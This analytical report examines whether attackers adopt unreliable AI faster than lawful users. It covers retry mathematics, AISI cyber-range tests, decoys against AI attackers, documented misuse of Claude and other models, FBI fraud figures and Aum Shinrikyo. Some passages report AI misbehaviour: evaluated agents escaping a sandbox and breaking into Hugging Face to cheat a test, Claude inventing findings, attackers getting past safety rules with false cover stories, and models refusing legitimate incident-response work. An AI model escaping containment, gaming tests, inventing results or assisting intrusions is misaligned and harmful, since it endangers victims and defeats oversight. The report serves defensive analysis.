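If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker's chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the pass@k formula. When p is 5%, 14 attempts give a roughly even chance and 60 give about 95%. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts, so an attacker whose tool works once in a thousand tries needs about 3,000.

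Attackers also need enough time for all these attempts. At one attempt a day, 60 attempts take two months, and an attacker with a ten-day deadline has only a 40% chance of succeeding. Lohn gives the example of soldiers who need the door locks of a particular building to open when they arrive. In such a case, defenders may need to repel only a few attempts to delay the attacker until the crisis is over. They can also slow the attempts down, as websites do when they lock an account after several wrong passwords.

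### When the same target keeps resisting

Attempts on the same target are rarely independent, because whatever stopped the first one may stop the rest. Suppose each attempt works half the time on 10% of targets and never on the other 90%. The average success rate is still 5%, so an attacker who tries 60 different targets once each has a 95% chance of at least one success. But an attacker who picks one target at random and keeps trying has a 7.5% chance of success after two attempts and 9.7% after five, and can never get past 10%.

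An attacker also learns about the target from a failed attempt. After one failure, the chance that the target is weak falls from 10% to about 5%, so a second attempt on it has a 2.6% chance of working, compared with 5% for a new target. An opportunistic attacker should therefore move on after the first failure. A spy who needs one ministry's files can't switch targets, so retries help much less in a targeted attack.

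The same distinction applies to methods of attack. Lohn imagines a weak attacking system that finds a thousand possible methods, and a much stronger defending system that has already blocked a million. If both find methods at random from a large pool, the attacker may find one that the defender missed. If the defender has blocked 99.9% of the pool, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one method that still works. But if the defender finds everything that the attacker finds, all thousand of the attacker's methods will fail.

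Moving from target to target also has limits. Lohn points out that defenders share what they learn, often automatically, so security software everywhere may soon block an attack method that one company has detected. An opportunistic attacker who keeps using the same method may eventually run out of vulnerable targets.

### What AI systems gain from trying again

In experiments on AI models, retries help, but less than the formula for independent attempts predicts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five sets of difficult problems in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Most of the team works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Each run could submit up to 999 answers, and only the best one counted.

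Repeated submissions raised scores on all five sets, by 6 percentage points (in mathematics) to 17 (on expert questions). Final scores were 1.1 to 1.7 times as high as first-answer scores. In mathematics and medicine, 90% of the gain came within three submissions. If the models had a fair and independent chance at every problem, their scores would have kept rising towards 100%. Many of the problems they still failed were probably closer to the immune targets, at least at that computing budget. However, successive answers within a run aren't fresh attempts, and the researchers stopped runs that kept repeating the same answer.

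Retries can help more when the model gets feedback on whether each attempt succeeded. On the expert questions, repeated submissions added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they didn't. In one of the two software tests, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without, and in the other three sets the feedback made no significant difference. Attackers often get such feedback automatically, for example by seeing whether a stolen password works.

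McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with several shorter ones that used the same total computing. Splitting the budget helped most when the model only had to answer questions, and least when it had to work in an environment that changed as it acted, such as a computer system. A break-in involves working in that kind of environment, so a thousand short parallel attempts may help a hacker less than they would help someone writing phishing messages. The comparison did not include hacking tasks, so this is an inference from other technical work.

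Longer runs did help with hacking. All ten models that AISI tested on 71 security puzzles were still improving when they reached the budget limit. But AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rises log-linearly with computing, which means that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount of progress. If getting one step further in an attack takes twice the original computing, getting two steps further takes four times as much, and three steps takes eight times. The cost per attempt, c, can therefore grow quickly for an attacker who wants to get much further.

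### Attacks with many steps

Many attacks require a series of successes. If an attack has 20 steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack works about 1% of the time. An attacker who had to start again after every failure would need about 260 runs for a 95% chance of finishing one.

The attacker does far better if they can retry a failed step without restarting the attack. With three independent tries at each step, the chance of passing a step rises to 99.2%, and the chance of completing all 20 steps to 85%. Recovering from mistakes can therefore matter more than avoiding them. But retrying works only if the attacker notices the mistake and it hasn't alerted anyone or broken the system. Retrying also doesn't help with a step that the AI cannot do at all, and one such step is enough to stop the attack.

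AISI tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take people 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps. By May, a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, as AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer Mythos version was also the first model to complete a second range, based on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

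An agent with only one try at each step would need to succeed at 96% of steps to finish a 32-step attack three times in ten, and at about 98% to finish it six times in ten. These agents could retry steps, so they may have made many more mistakes than those rates allow and recovered from them.

A success rate of 3 in 10 could be enough for an attacker who can retry. If the attempts are independent, three of them give a 66% chance of at least one success, and nine give 96%. But ten attempts are a small sample, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%, and the difference between 3 and 6 successes out of 10 could be due to chance.

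The ranges are also much easier to attack than a well-defended company's network. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody is trying to stop it, and actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. As of July, AISI's ranges still had no active defenders, so they measure how far an agent can get when failed attempts have no consequences, which is the assumption most favourable to the attacker.

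Tests by Ensign InfoSecurity, a cybersecurity firm, suggest that later stages of an attack are harder than the first. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports that all ten leading models in Ensign's study broke into the test system, a step the firm called a "trivial task". At least half then struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently. Counting those models' successful break-ins would greatly overstate how many attacks they completed.

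The best models may do better than this. AISI reports that when it tested several models on its own cloud systems, the most capable ones combined separate flaws, moved between systems and reached data they had no permission to see. This is consistent with Ensign's result, because an attacker can choose the strongest model and ignore the half that struggle.

### How much of a head start reliability gives

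An attacker who can retry can use a system that works half the time, while a lawful user may have to wait until it works 80% or 99% of the time. Researchers can estimate this wait from time horizons. A system's 80% horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its 50% horizon is longer, because systems tend to fail more often on longer tasks.

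Using data from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, AISI calculates that the 80% horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 50% and 80% horizons for its own hacking tasks were both doubling every eight months. If the two horizons grow at the same rate, a task that AI systems can do half the time today will come within the 80% horizon after a fairly predictable delay.

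Suppose the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon. It has to double 2.3 times to reach the current 50% horizon, which takes about ten months at METR's rate. A user who needs 80% reliability would start using AI for a given task about ten months after an attacker who accepts 50%. For a user who needs 99%, the delay would be about 32 months if success rates fall with task length along a logistic curve, a common assumption in such estimates.

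On these assumptions, tolerance of failure gives attackers a head start of one to three years. If lawful adoption takes decades, most of that time must have other causes, such as liability, regulation and the time it takes to reorganise work. Unreliability could delay adoption for much longer in some ordinary jobs, though. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability on general-assistant tasks hardly improved over two years, so a doubling time based on software tasks may be a poor guide to those jobs.

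Attackers' head start can also disappear when a system nearly always works, because they then gain little from tolerating failure. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview succeeded almost every time on the longest of AISI's narrow hacking tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours.

### The cost of exposure

In all these calculations, a failed attempt leaves the attacker free to try again. Suppose instead that each failure has a probability d of alerting a defender who then ends the attack. Every attempt has three possible outcomes: it succeeds, it fails and gives the attacker away, or it fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. Only the first two settle the contest, so the chance that success comes first is

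p/(p + (1 − p)d).

If p is 5% and d is 1%, the attacker has an 84% chance of succeeding before the defender notices. Raising d to 10% cuts that chance to 34%. The table compares these odds with those for the 20-step attack, in which the attacker can repeat any failed step until the defender notices.

| Chance that a failure exposes the attacker (d) | One-step attack, p = 5% | 20-step attack, p = 80% per step |
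|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 95% |
| 10% | 34% | 61% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Without detection, both attackers are certain to succeed eventually if they keep trying. Even a modest chance of detection limits their overall chance of success, and the limit is lower for the one-step attacker, who expects to fail 19 times for each success.

An attacker who is exposed can lose more than one attack. Lohn's caveat about failed attacks matters here because defenders can use what an attack reveals to make later campaigns harder, or trace the attack to its source and disrupt the equipment behind it. Even rare losses of this kind can matter. If 1% of the fraudster's failures led to the loss of $20,000 worth of accounts and servers, the average loss would be $200 per failure, enough to raise the threshold from 0.1% to about 9%, as in the earlier example.

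Some attackers also need more than one success. Lohn notes that an attacker who wants to stay inside a network may have to break in again each time the defender finds and expels them. A spy with a 90% chance of staying hidden in any given week has only a 35% chance of staying hidden for ten weeks, and so needs consistent performance, much as a lawful user does.

Better AI could reduce exposure as well as failure. Malicious programs that spread widely often reach machines the attacker had no interest in, where somebody may discover them. Lohn suggests that an AI agent could choose its victims more carefully and so attack fewer of them. That would lower d, but with fewer attacks, a low success rate would be harder to tolerate.

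### Decoys

Defenders can raise d by planting decoys, such as fake passwords or servers that no honest user has reason to use. Anyone who uses one sets off an alarm. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, proposes decoys designed for AI attackers.

The most widely reported evidence comes from Horizon3, a company that sells automated security tests. Its white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises "Honeyquest for LLMs", a study by company researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton. They showed 21 AI models 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as lists of files, and asked which items were worth attacking. The models chose decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the 47 human security testers in an earlier study. When models identified an item as a trap in their reasoning, they attacked it anyway 73% of the time.

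If these rates applied to a real attack, an AI agent that came across three decoys would have about a 1% chance of avoiding all of them, while a person would have about a 25% chance. But there are good reasons to doubt that they do. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, hrbrmstr (2026) points out that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory, and that the study covered only the early stage, when an attacker looks for a way in. The models also recognised more of the real weaknesses than people did (77.6% against 44%), so they may simply have marked more items of every kind, which carried no penalty in a questionnaire.

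The decoys also did not significantly reduce the AI models' attacks on real weaknesses, whereas people in the earlier study attacked real weaknesses 22% less often when decoys were present. An AI attacker may therefore set off an alarm and break in anyway, so the decoy is useful only if somebody responds in time. Horizon3's chief executive, whose company has a commercial interest in such findings, told The Straits Times that well-placed decoys and a fast response could make AI attackers "completely obsolete", but added that a capable attacker might still recognise the deception.

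*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi 2026), a small experiment by an independent researcher, separates the two ways of stopping an attack. Ghifiardi ran a small AI model against a mock database that leaked a working key, and the model stole the records in all 20 sessions. It never succeeded when he closed the leak, with or without a decoy key in its place. The decoy's only measurable benefit over closing the leak alone was that it exposed the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions, after which the system blocked it. Closing the leak had reduced p to about zero, while the decoy raised d.

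Ghifiardi also found that the position of a decoy matters. In an exploratory test with a different model, the agent found a real leak first and ignored the decoys beside it. In another test, a legitimate AI agent used the decoy even though it already had the correct key, and the system blocked it. As companies give more work to AI agents, decoys may produce more false alarms. These tests used small models in an artificial setting, so stronger agents could behave differently.

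Decoys can also waste an attacker's time and money. *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, describes 773 runs in which seven AI models attacked a test system on Amazon's cloud. With only ordinary decoys, 70 of 71 runs achieved at least one of the attacker's objectives. When Tracebit added nine kinds of trap designed to mislead AI, only 13 of 70 runs did. Average spending on AI per objective rose from $1.33 to $31.10.

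The higher price would deter few attackers, since $31 is little to someone who expects to steal $2,000. The fall in successful runs matters more, but it varied greatly between models. GPT-6 Astra still succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, while four other models failed in all 40 of theirs. The average success rate of 19% is therefore a poor guide to an attacker's chances, which depend heavily on the model. Two independent runs with GPT-6 Astra would give a 96% chance of at least one success, while repeated runs with one of the weaker models might never work. Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive, so the protection may weaken as models improve.

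An attacker's instructions can also affect how an agent handles decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying AI attackers, cites a test in which an agent recognised decoys 19% of the time by default and 97% with suitable clues. However, hrbrmstr describes an earlier Tracebit experiment in which warning AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. A suspicious agent may avoid real targets along with fake ones, as some agents did in Tracebit's later study after reading a false report that the real targets were decoys.

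### Persistence in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in an attempt to cheat on the test. The incident shows how an AI system can succeed through persistence, although it was not misuse, because nobody had told the agents to attack the company. David Mytton, chief executive of the security company Arcjet, writes in a commentary for SC Media that the attack involved more than 17,000 actions, most of which achieved nothing. He argues that a skilled person could have found the same flaws but could not have kept up that volume of work for days.

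Those 17,000 actions were not 17,000 separate attacks, and many may have looked harmless. Still, an attacker who relies on persistence alone needs d to be very low. For even a 50% chance of making 17,000 failed attempts unnoticed, d can be at most about 0.004%, or one alarm in 25,000 failures. Otherwise the attacker has to succeed before the defenders respond.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the first signs of the attack but did not prevent the break-in. The attack's many failed actions left a long trail of evidence, and the company used AI to reconstruct the timeline from it in hours, which would have been impractical by hand. The company first tried commercial models through their developers' online services, but the models' safety rules blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack code. It had to use a model it could run on its own computers instead.

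## How quickly attackers have taken up AI so far

By late 2025, AI was doing most of the hands-on work in some intrusions into computer systems. It is harder to tell whether attackers took up AI sooner than lawful users, as the reliability asymmetry predicts, because most of the evidence comes from detected attacks. The answer may also differ between intrusion and fraud, which relies on deceiving people.

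### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the case that Bulut used to show that unreliable AI can still help attackers. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI tool for programmers, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

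Human attackers chose the targets and approved the most important steps. They told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences, and they split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

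Most of the attacks apparently failed. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins, and if that means four or five, the group got into about 15% of its targets. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check all its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

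The case supports the reliability asymmetry because the group let an unreliable system do most of the work, even though spies have good reason to avoid a careless assistant. The group's sustained activity led to its detection, and Anthropic banned its accounts, warned victims and published a description of its methods. This may have done the group little harm, however, because there is evidence that it had already passed some of its access to other teams for longer operations.

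### Six hundred firewalls in 39 days

The second case involved much less skilled attackers. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who got into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control the traffic into and out of a network) in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attackers looked for firewalls with login pages open to the internet and tried common passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls' software.

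AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, rates the attackers' own skills as low to medium. The attackers used at least two commercial AI services to write software, plan attacks and draft reports. Inside some networks they copied every user's login details and targeted the backup servers, which suggests they were preparing to demand a ransom. AWS does not report any ransom demand.

The attackers kept notes of their failures. Often the owner had already fixed a flaw or closed off access, and the attackers concluded that one victim's most important systems were "well-protected". According to AWS, they failed at almost everything beyond the simplest automated attacks. The AI gave them technically accurate instructions, but they could not adapt when a network differed from the plan. They then moved on to easier targets, which makes sense for an opportunistic attacker when failures on the same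 target tend to repeat.

AWS believes that a campaign of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible, though the techniques were well known. AWS does not say how many firewalls the attackers tried, so the failure rate they tolerated is unknown. Six hundred successes could be 10% of 6,000 attempts or 0.01% of six million. There were fewer than 600 victims, because some organisations owned several of the firewalls.

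### The theft of Mexican government data

Reports of the third case agree on the outline but not on the details. In an early account based on research by the Israeli start-up Gambit Security, Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that an unknown user asked Claude in Spanish to find weaknesses in government networks, write code to exploit them and automate data theft. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) puts the amount stolen at 150 gigabytes.

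SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* attributes the attack to one person, who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 between December 2025 and February 2026. Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands sent to government computers. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, counts at least ten agencies rather than nine. The campaign lasted about a month according to Claims Journal and two and a half months according to Live Science. All these accounts rely on Gambit, so their agreement on other points is not independent confirmation.

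The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, quotes a news report that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and ran thousands of commands. The attacker had at first claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty programme, in which an organisation pays outsiders to find its flaws. An attacker who loses nothing from a refusal can simply try again with a better story. Anthropic later banned the accounts, but the data had already been stolen.

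| Campaign | Attacker | Reported scale | Reported difficulties | Origin of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, detected September 2025 | Group linked to the Chinese state | About 30 targets and a handful of break-ins | Invented findings and passwords that did not work | Anthropic's own data on how people use Claude |
| Firewalls, January to February 2026 | Russian-speaking person or small group | More than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries | Failure at almost everything except the simplest attacks | Files that the attackers left exposed, which AWS found |
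| Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026 | Unknown person or small group | Nine or ten agencies and 150 gigabytes of data | Warnings from Claude before it complied | Gambit Security, through press reports |

AI mainly helped these attackers do familiar things faster or on a larger scale. Anthropic found that the espionage group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools, and its custom software mostly connected Claude to them. A tax record stolen by a familiar method is just as useful to a criminal, but basic precautions still work against such methods. A second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, would have stopped many of the firewall break-ins.

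### Fraud losses and what counts as AI-related

Official figures on fraud are better than those on intrusion, but they measure AI use only indirectly. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 AI-related complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

A complaint is AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", whether or not the criminal used AI. If a fraudster promises huge profits from a nonexistent AI trading program, the victim's complaint will probably mention AI, even if the fraudster wrote every message by hand. But a victim who doesn't realise that a chatbot wrote the messages has no reason to mention AI.

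Victims lost $632 million to AI-related investment fraud and more than $8 billion to investment fraud overall. The FBI takes this gap as a sign that many victims do not recognise when AI is used. It may be right, but the gap would look the same if most of the fraudsters had not used AI.

The table compares AI-related losses with all losses for several types of crime. In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. The last row combines the five types that the FBI classes as cyber threats: data breaches, ransomware, other malicious software, botnets and the hijacking of phone numbers.

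| Type of crime | All losses in 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
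| Cyber threats | $518 million | $6 million | 1.2% |

Investment fraud makes up at least 71% of AI-related losses. Outside investment fraud, the difference between fraud and intrusion is small, and AI-related shares are lower for business email compromise and fake technical support than for cyber threats. These figures give only weak support to the idea that fraudsters have adopted AI faster than hackers. Scams that falsely promise profits from AI could also explain part of the high share in investment fraud.

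Intrusions are probably the harder of the two to classify. Someone who hears a cloned voice may later realize it was fake, but a company can rarely tell from a locked computer whether AI wrote the ransomware. Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and they reported no losses. But the FBI's ransomware figures leave out lost business, and some victims report no amount, so these attacks may still have caused harm.

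Voice-cloning scams attract a lot of attention but account for a small share of reported losses. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to AI-related "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Even if the true figure were ten times as high, it would be well under 1% of all reported losses.

The figures also don't show a trend, because 2025 was the first year the FBI recorded whether complaints mentioned AI. The 26% rise in total losses that year is not strong evidence of an effect of AI, because losses rose faster in 2021 (about 64%) and 2022 (49%), and ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. Even if none of the AI-related losses would have happened without AI, they would explain only about a fifth of the increase in 2025.

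AI may also save the largest fraud operations less money than one might expect. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes most of it to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. AI lets scammers produce thousands more conversations, each slightly different, but the forced labour it replaces already let these groups hold many at once for very little money.

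### What criminals say to one another

Criminals' discussions suggest that uptake has been patchy. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 threads containing AI-related keywords from a large archive of underground cybercrime forums, covering November 2022 to December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 others. The team later extended the study to July 2026 with a smaller sample.

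Criminals showed great interest in "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as free of safety rules, but there was little sign that they found these chatbots useful. Most of the discussion was speculation and requests for free access. People who claimed to have built one well-known product admitted it was just an unrestricted version of ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used such tools to learn hacking or make working attack software.

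Mainstream chatbots were more useful, but mainly to people who could already program. They used AI to correct errors and write routine code, much as they had previously used search engines. Beginners often couldn't tell which part of the AI's code was broken. They also had little reason to tolerate an unreliable AI, because the forums are full of free, ready-made attack scripts that work.

Some criminals worried about reliability as a business would. One forum user was "a bit hesitant to deploy this in production" without knowing how often it would work (the researchers altered the wording to protect identities). Another expected AI-written code to cause endless trouble later. People who sell criminal services have customers to keep, so they may require about as much reliability as a small software company would before adopting AI.

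Uptake was much stronger in schemes that already depended on enormous numbers of attempts. Forum users generated articles for spam websites, ran fake social media accounts and used AI in romance scams. Many of these schemes earned only a few hundred dollars a week and still required a lot of human work. By the second quarter of 2023, one seller was offering fake nude images of real women for a dollar each. Such a seller loses almost nothing from a bad image, so this kind of abuse could start very early.

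Widespread use of AI can also make a scheme less profitable if people grow wary of it. The fraudster in the earlier example needs one victim in a thousand attempts to break even. If AI at first finds two in a thousand, but suspicion later cuts this to one in two thousand, the fraudster loses money. Romance scammers complained that potential victims had become suspicious of automated messages, and that some now talked to chatbots instead. Some scammers responded by offering fewer, more personal conversations at a higher price.

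Safety rules seem to have slowed some criminals down. After late 2024, forum users had trouble finding jailbreaks (ways to make a chatbot ignore its rules) that worked for more than a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safety rules make AI harder to use on a large scale, even when people can get around them. But the Mexican case shows that a determined attacker may need to get around them only once.

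The study does not cover state agencies or closed criminal groups, and successful criminals may keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed hacking, the forums would probably have filled with guides and tools for sale, as they did after earlier innovations. This is reasonable, but little discussion does not necessarily mean little use. Discussion of AI-written articles also declined after an early peak, and the researchers suggest that criminals stopped asking questions because the method worked.

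### Attacks that nobody reports

Investigators are more likely to find careless attackers than careful ones. AWS learned so much about the firewall campaign because the attackers had left their plans and stolen data unencrypted on a public server. Suppose there are 80 careful campaigns, each with a 5% chance of discovery, and 20 careless ones, each with a 60% chance. On average, investigators would find 4 careful campaigns and 12 careless ones. Three quarters of the known campaigns would then be careless, although only a fifth of all campaigns were.

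AI developers can see only some of the malicious use of AI. Anthropic knows how people use Claude, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no trace in any developer's data. Attackers who use AI only to improve their writing may also go unnoticed, because their requests look like everyone else's. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent attackers who use commercial models heavily.

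Companies also choose which cases to publish. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend, and that AI developers and security companies rarely release the data behind their reports. They also cite a rebuttal to Anthropic's account of AI-assisted espionage, which suggests a high failure rate. AI developers have mixed motives because a report of misuse can embarrass them but also advertise how capable their model is and how well they monitor it.

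A growing number of reported cases may reflect changes in reporting more than changes in attacks. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, attaches one group label to Anthropic's espionage report of November 2025 and 37 to Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. The increase could come from more misuse, better detection or a decision to include more cases in one report.

Counting incidents also ignores their size. The OECD runs a monitor that classifies events from news coverage. It marks its summaries as AI-generated, and they do not represent the OECD's official views. One entry, *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), concerns a single government, while another, *AI-Augmented Cyberattack Compromises 600+ FortiGate Firewalls Globally* (2026), concerns victims in more than 55 countries, yet each would add one to a count of incidents. An AI-written scam that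 cost a pensioner $300 would probably never reach the news, so it would not be counted.

### Whether attackers were faster

Whether attackers have taken up AI faster than lawful users depends on which lawful users they are compared with, but they have clearly used it for tasks where many lawful organisations would still consider it too unreliable. The espionage group let an AI assistant that invented findings do 80 to 90% of the work in its operation. A hospital would not give such an assistant that much of the work on its own network.

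On this evidence, however, programmers adopted AI at about the same time as attackers. The espionage group and the Mexican hacker both used a commercial coding tool made for lawful customers. Widespread use of Claude for coding began on the underground forums around January 2026, and Hughes and colleagues observe that the legitimate software industry was making the same change. They found the same complaints in both places, including that nobody could maintain the code.

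Hughes and colleagues suggest that criminals may sometimes follow lawful businesses in adopting AI. The criminals they studied lack investors and research budgets, and must contend with the police and with cheating by other criminals, so many experiments fail before they can grow. Most businesses have not yet managed to automate their work fully with AI agents. If they do, the researchers expect new criminal markets to appear. The asymmetry predicts the opposite order, though this account describes small-time criminals better than states.

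It is even harder to judge who has gained more from AI. McKinsey's survey counts any organisation that regularly uses AI in at least one function. A gang that regularly uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in its emails would meet that standard, but it would rarely appear in a list of incidents, which mostly contains attacks that succeeded or that someone found remarkable. A comparable count of lawful users would include only the AI projects that made the news.

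### A fair test

A fair test would compare how quickly legitimate users and attackers took up the same capability over the same period. For coding agents, researchers could estimate when weekly use reached 10% among professional programmers and when it reached 10% among people who write criminal software. They could do the same for voice cloning in call centres and in telephone fraud. The forum archive could supply some of the criminal figures, but researchers would need to interview offenders to reach those who do not post.

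Random samples would solve some of the problems with victims' reports. Investigators could examine 1,000 randomly chosen frauds and break-ins and record whether the attacker used AI, for which step, and what the evidence was. If they found AI in 30% of the cases, the margin of error from sampling would be about three percentage points. Repeating this each year would show a trend more reliably than counts based on the FBI's current label, which could rise simply because people become more likely to mention AI. Investigators would have to answer "unknown" in many cases, and they should report how many.

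To test attackers' tolerance of failure directly, researchers also need data on unsuccessful attempts. AI developers could publish how many suspected attacks they detect, how many targets each involves and how many succeed. Operators of decoy systems could record attempts that never reach a real victim. Researchers could then compare similar attackers with and without AI to see whether AI lowered their success rate, raised it, or left it unchanged while letting them try more often.

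Researchers could estimate the number of undetected campaigns by comparing independent lists, a method ecologists use to count wild animals. If an AI developer finds 40 campaigns, a security company finds 50, and 10 appear on both lists, the security company has found a quarter of the developer's campaigns. If it has found the same share of all campaigns, there are about 200 in total, and about 120 are on neither list. The true number would be higher if careful attackers tend to evade both companies. The companies would also have to share enough detail to tell when they have found the same campaign.

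## Whether tolerance of failure extends to catastrophic attacks

The evidence that attackers tolerate unreliable AI comes from fraud and computer break-ins, where they can usually try again with little effort or expense. Few groups have ever attempted an attack meant to kill many people or to disable systems that a whole society depends on, and such an attack may allow far fewer tries. Many steps have to work together, preparation can take months or years, and mistakes can injure the attackers or alert the police.

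Such a group could still have a very low adoption threshold. If it wants mass death above everything else, it assigns B an enormous value, and even a slim chance of success may seem worth an attempt. But the danger to everyone else depends on the success rate and the number of attempts.

### Aum Shinrikyo's failures and its success

The cult Aum Shinrikyo spent years trying to make biological weapons before its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reconstructed the programme with the help of key insiders. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek calls the programme the most extensive uncovered outside a state, drawing on an earlier edition of their study to which he had contributed. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of the biological programme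 had done doctoral studies in virology.

In 1990 and 1993, the cult released tonnes of material that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin or anthrax bacteria. It apparently harmed nobody, including members who exposed themselves by accident. Bleek thinks the most likely reason is that the cult never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium. He expects that even with a dangerous strain, the cult would have struggled to grow the bacteria, endangered its own members, and failed to spread the product effectively. Better advice on just one of these steps would not have been enough.

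Aum tolerated failure as readily as spammers do. Its members tested one product on mice, saw no toxic effect and released it anyway. In 1993, neighbours complained about the smell of a release, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. Failed attempts therefore had very little consequence for the cult, which fits the assumption behind the reliability asymmetry. Its later attempts failed too, probably because they had the same basic fault as the earlier ones.

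Fear of exposure hampered the cult in another way. Its members avoided buying bacteria from legitimate collections, presumably because investigators could have traced the purchase. They turned to worse suppliers and ended up with a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. Also in 1990, the police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, even though the police did not know about them.

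Aum had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Its subway attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. When former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig presented the first edition of his team's study, he explained that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

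Persistence therefore helped the cult only when it changed its method. Bleek warns that a failed attack may be a sign of a more successful one, so police who dismiss a harmless plot as incompetent could miss their best chance to stop the next one. He also cautions against generalising from such a strange and often bungling group. A more careful group might avoid some of Aum's mistakes, and could now ask an AI system for help.

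### How much laboratory skill an attacker needs

Danzig's "hands-on feel" is an example of tacit (unwritten) knowledge, which many experts consider a major barrier to biological weapons. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue with several colleagues that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and estimate how long a beginner would need to learn each kind:

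| Skill | Time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

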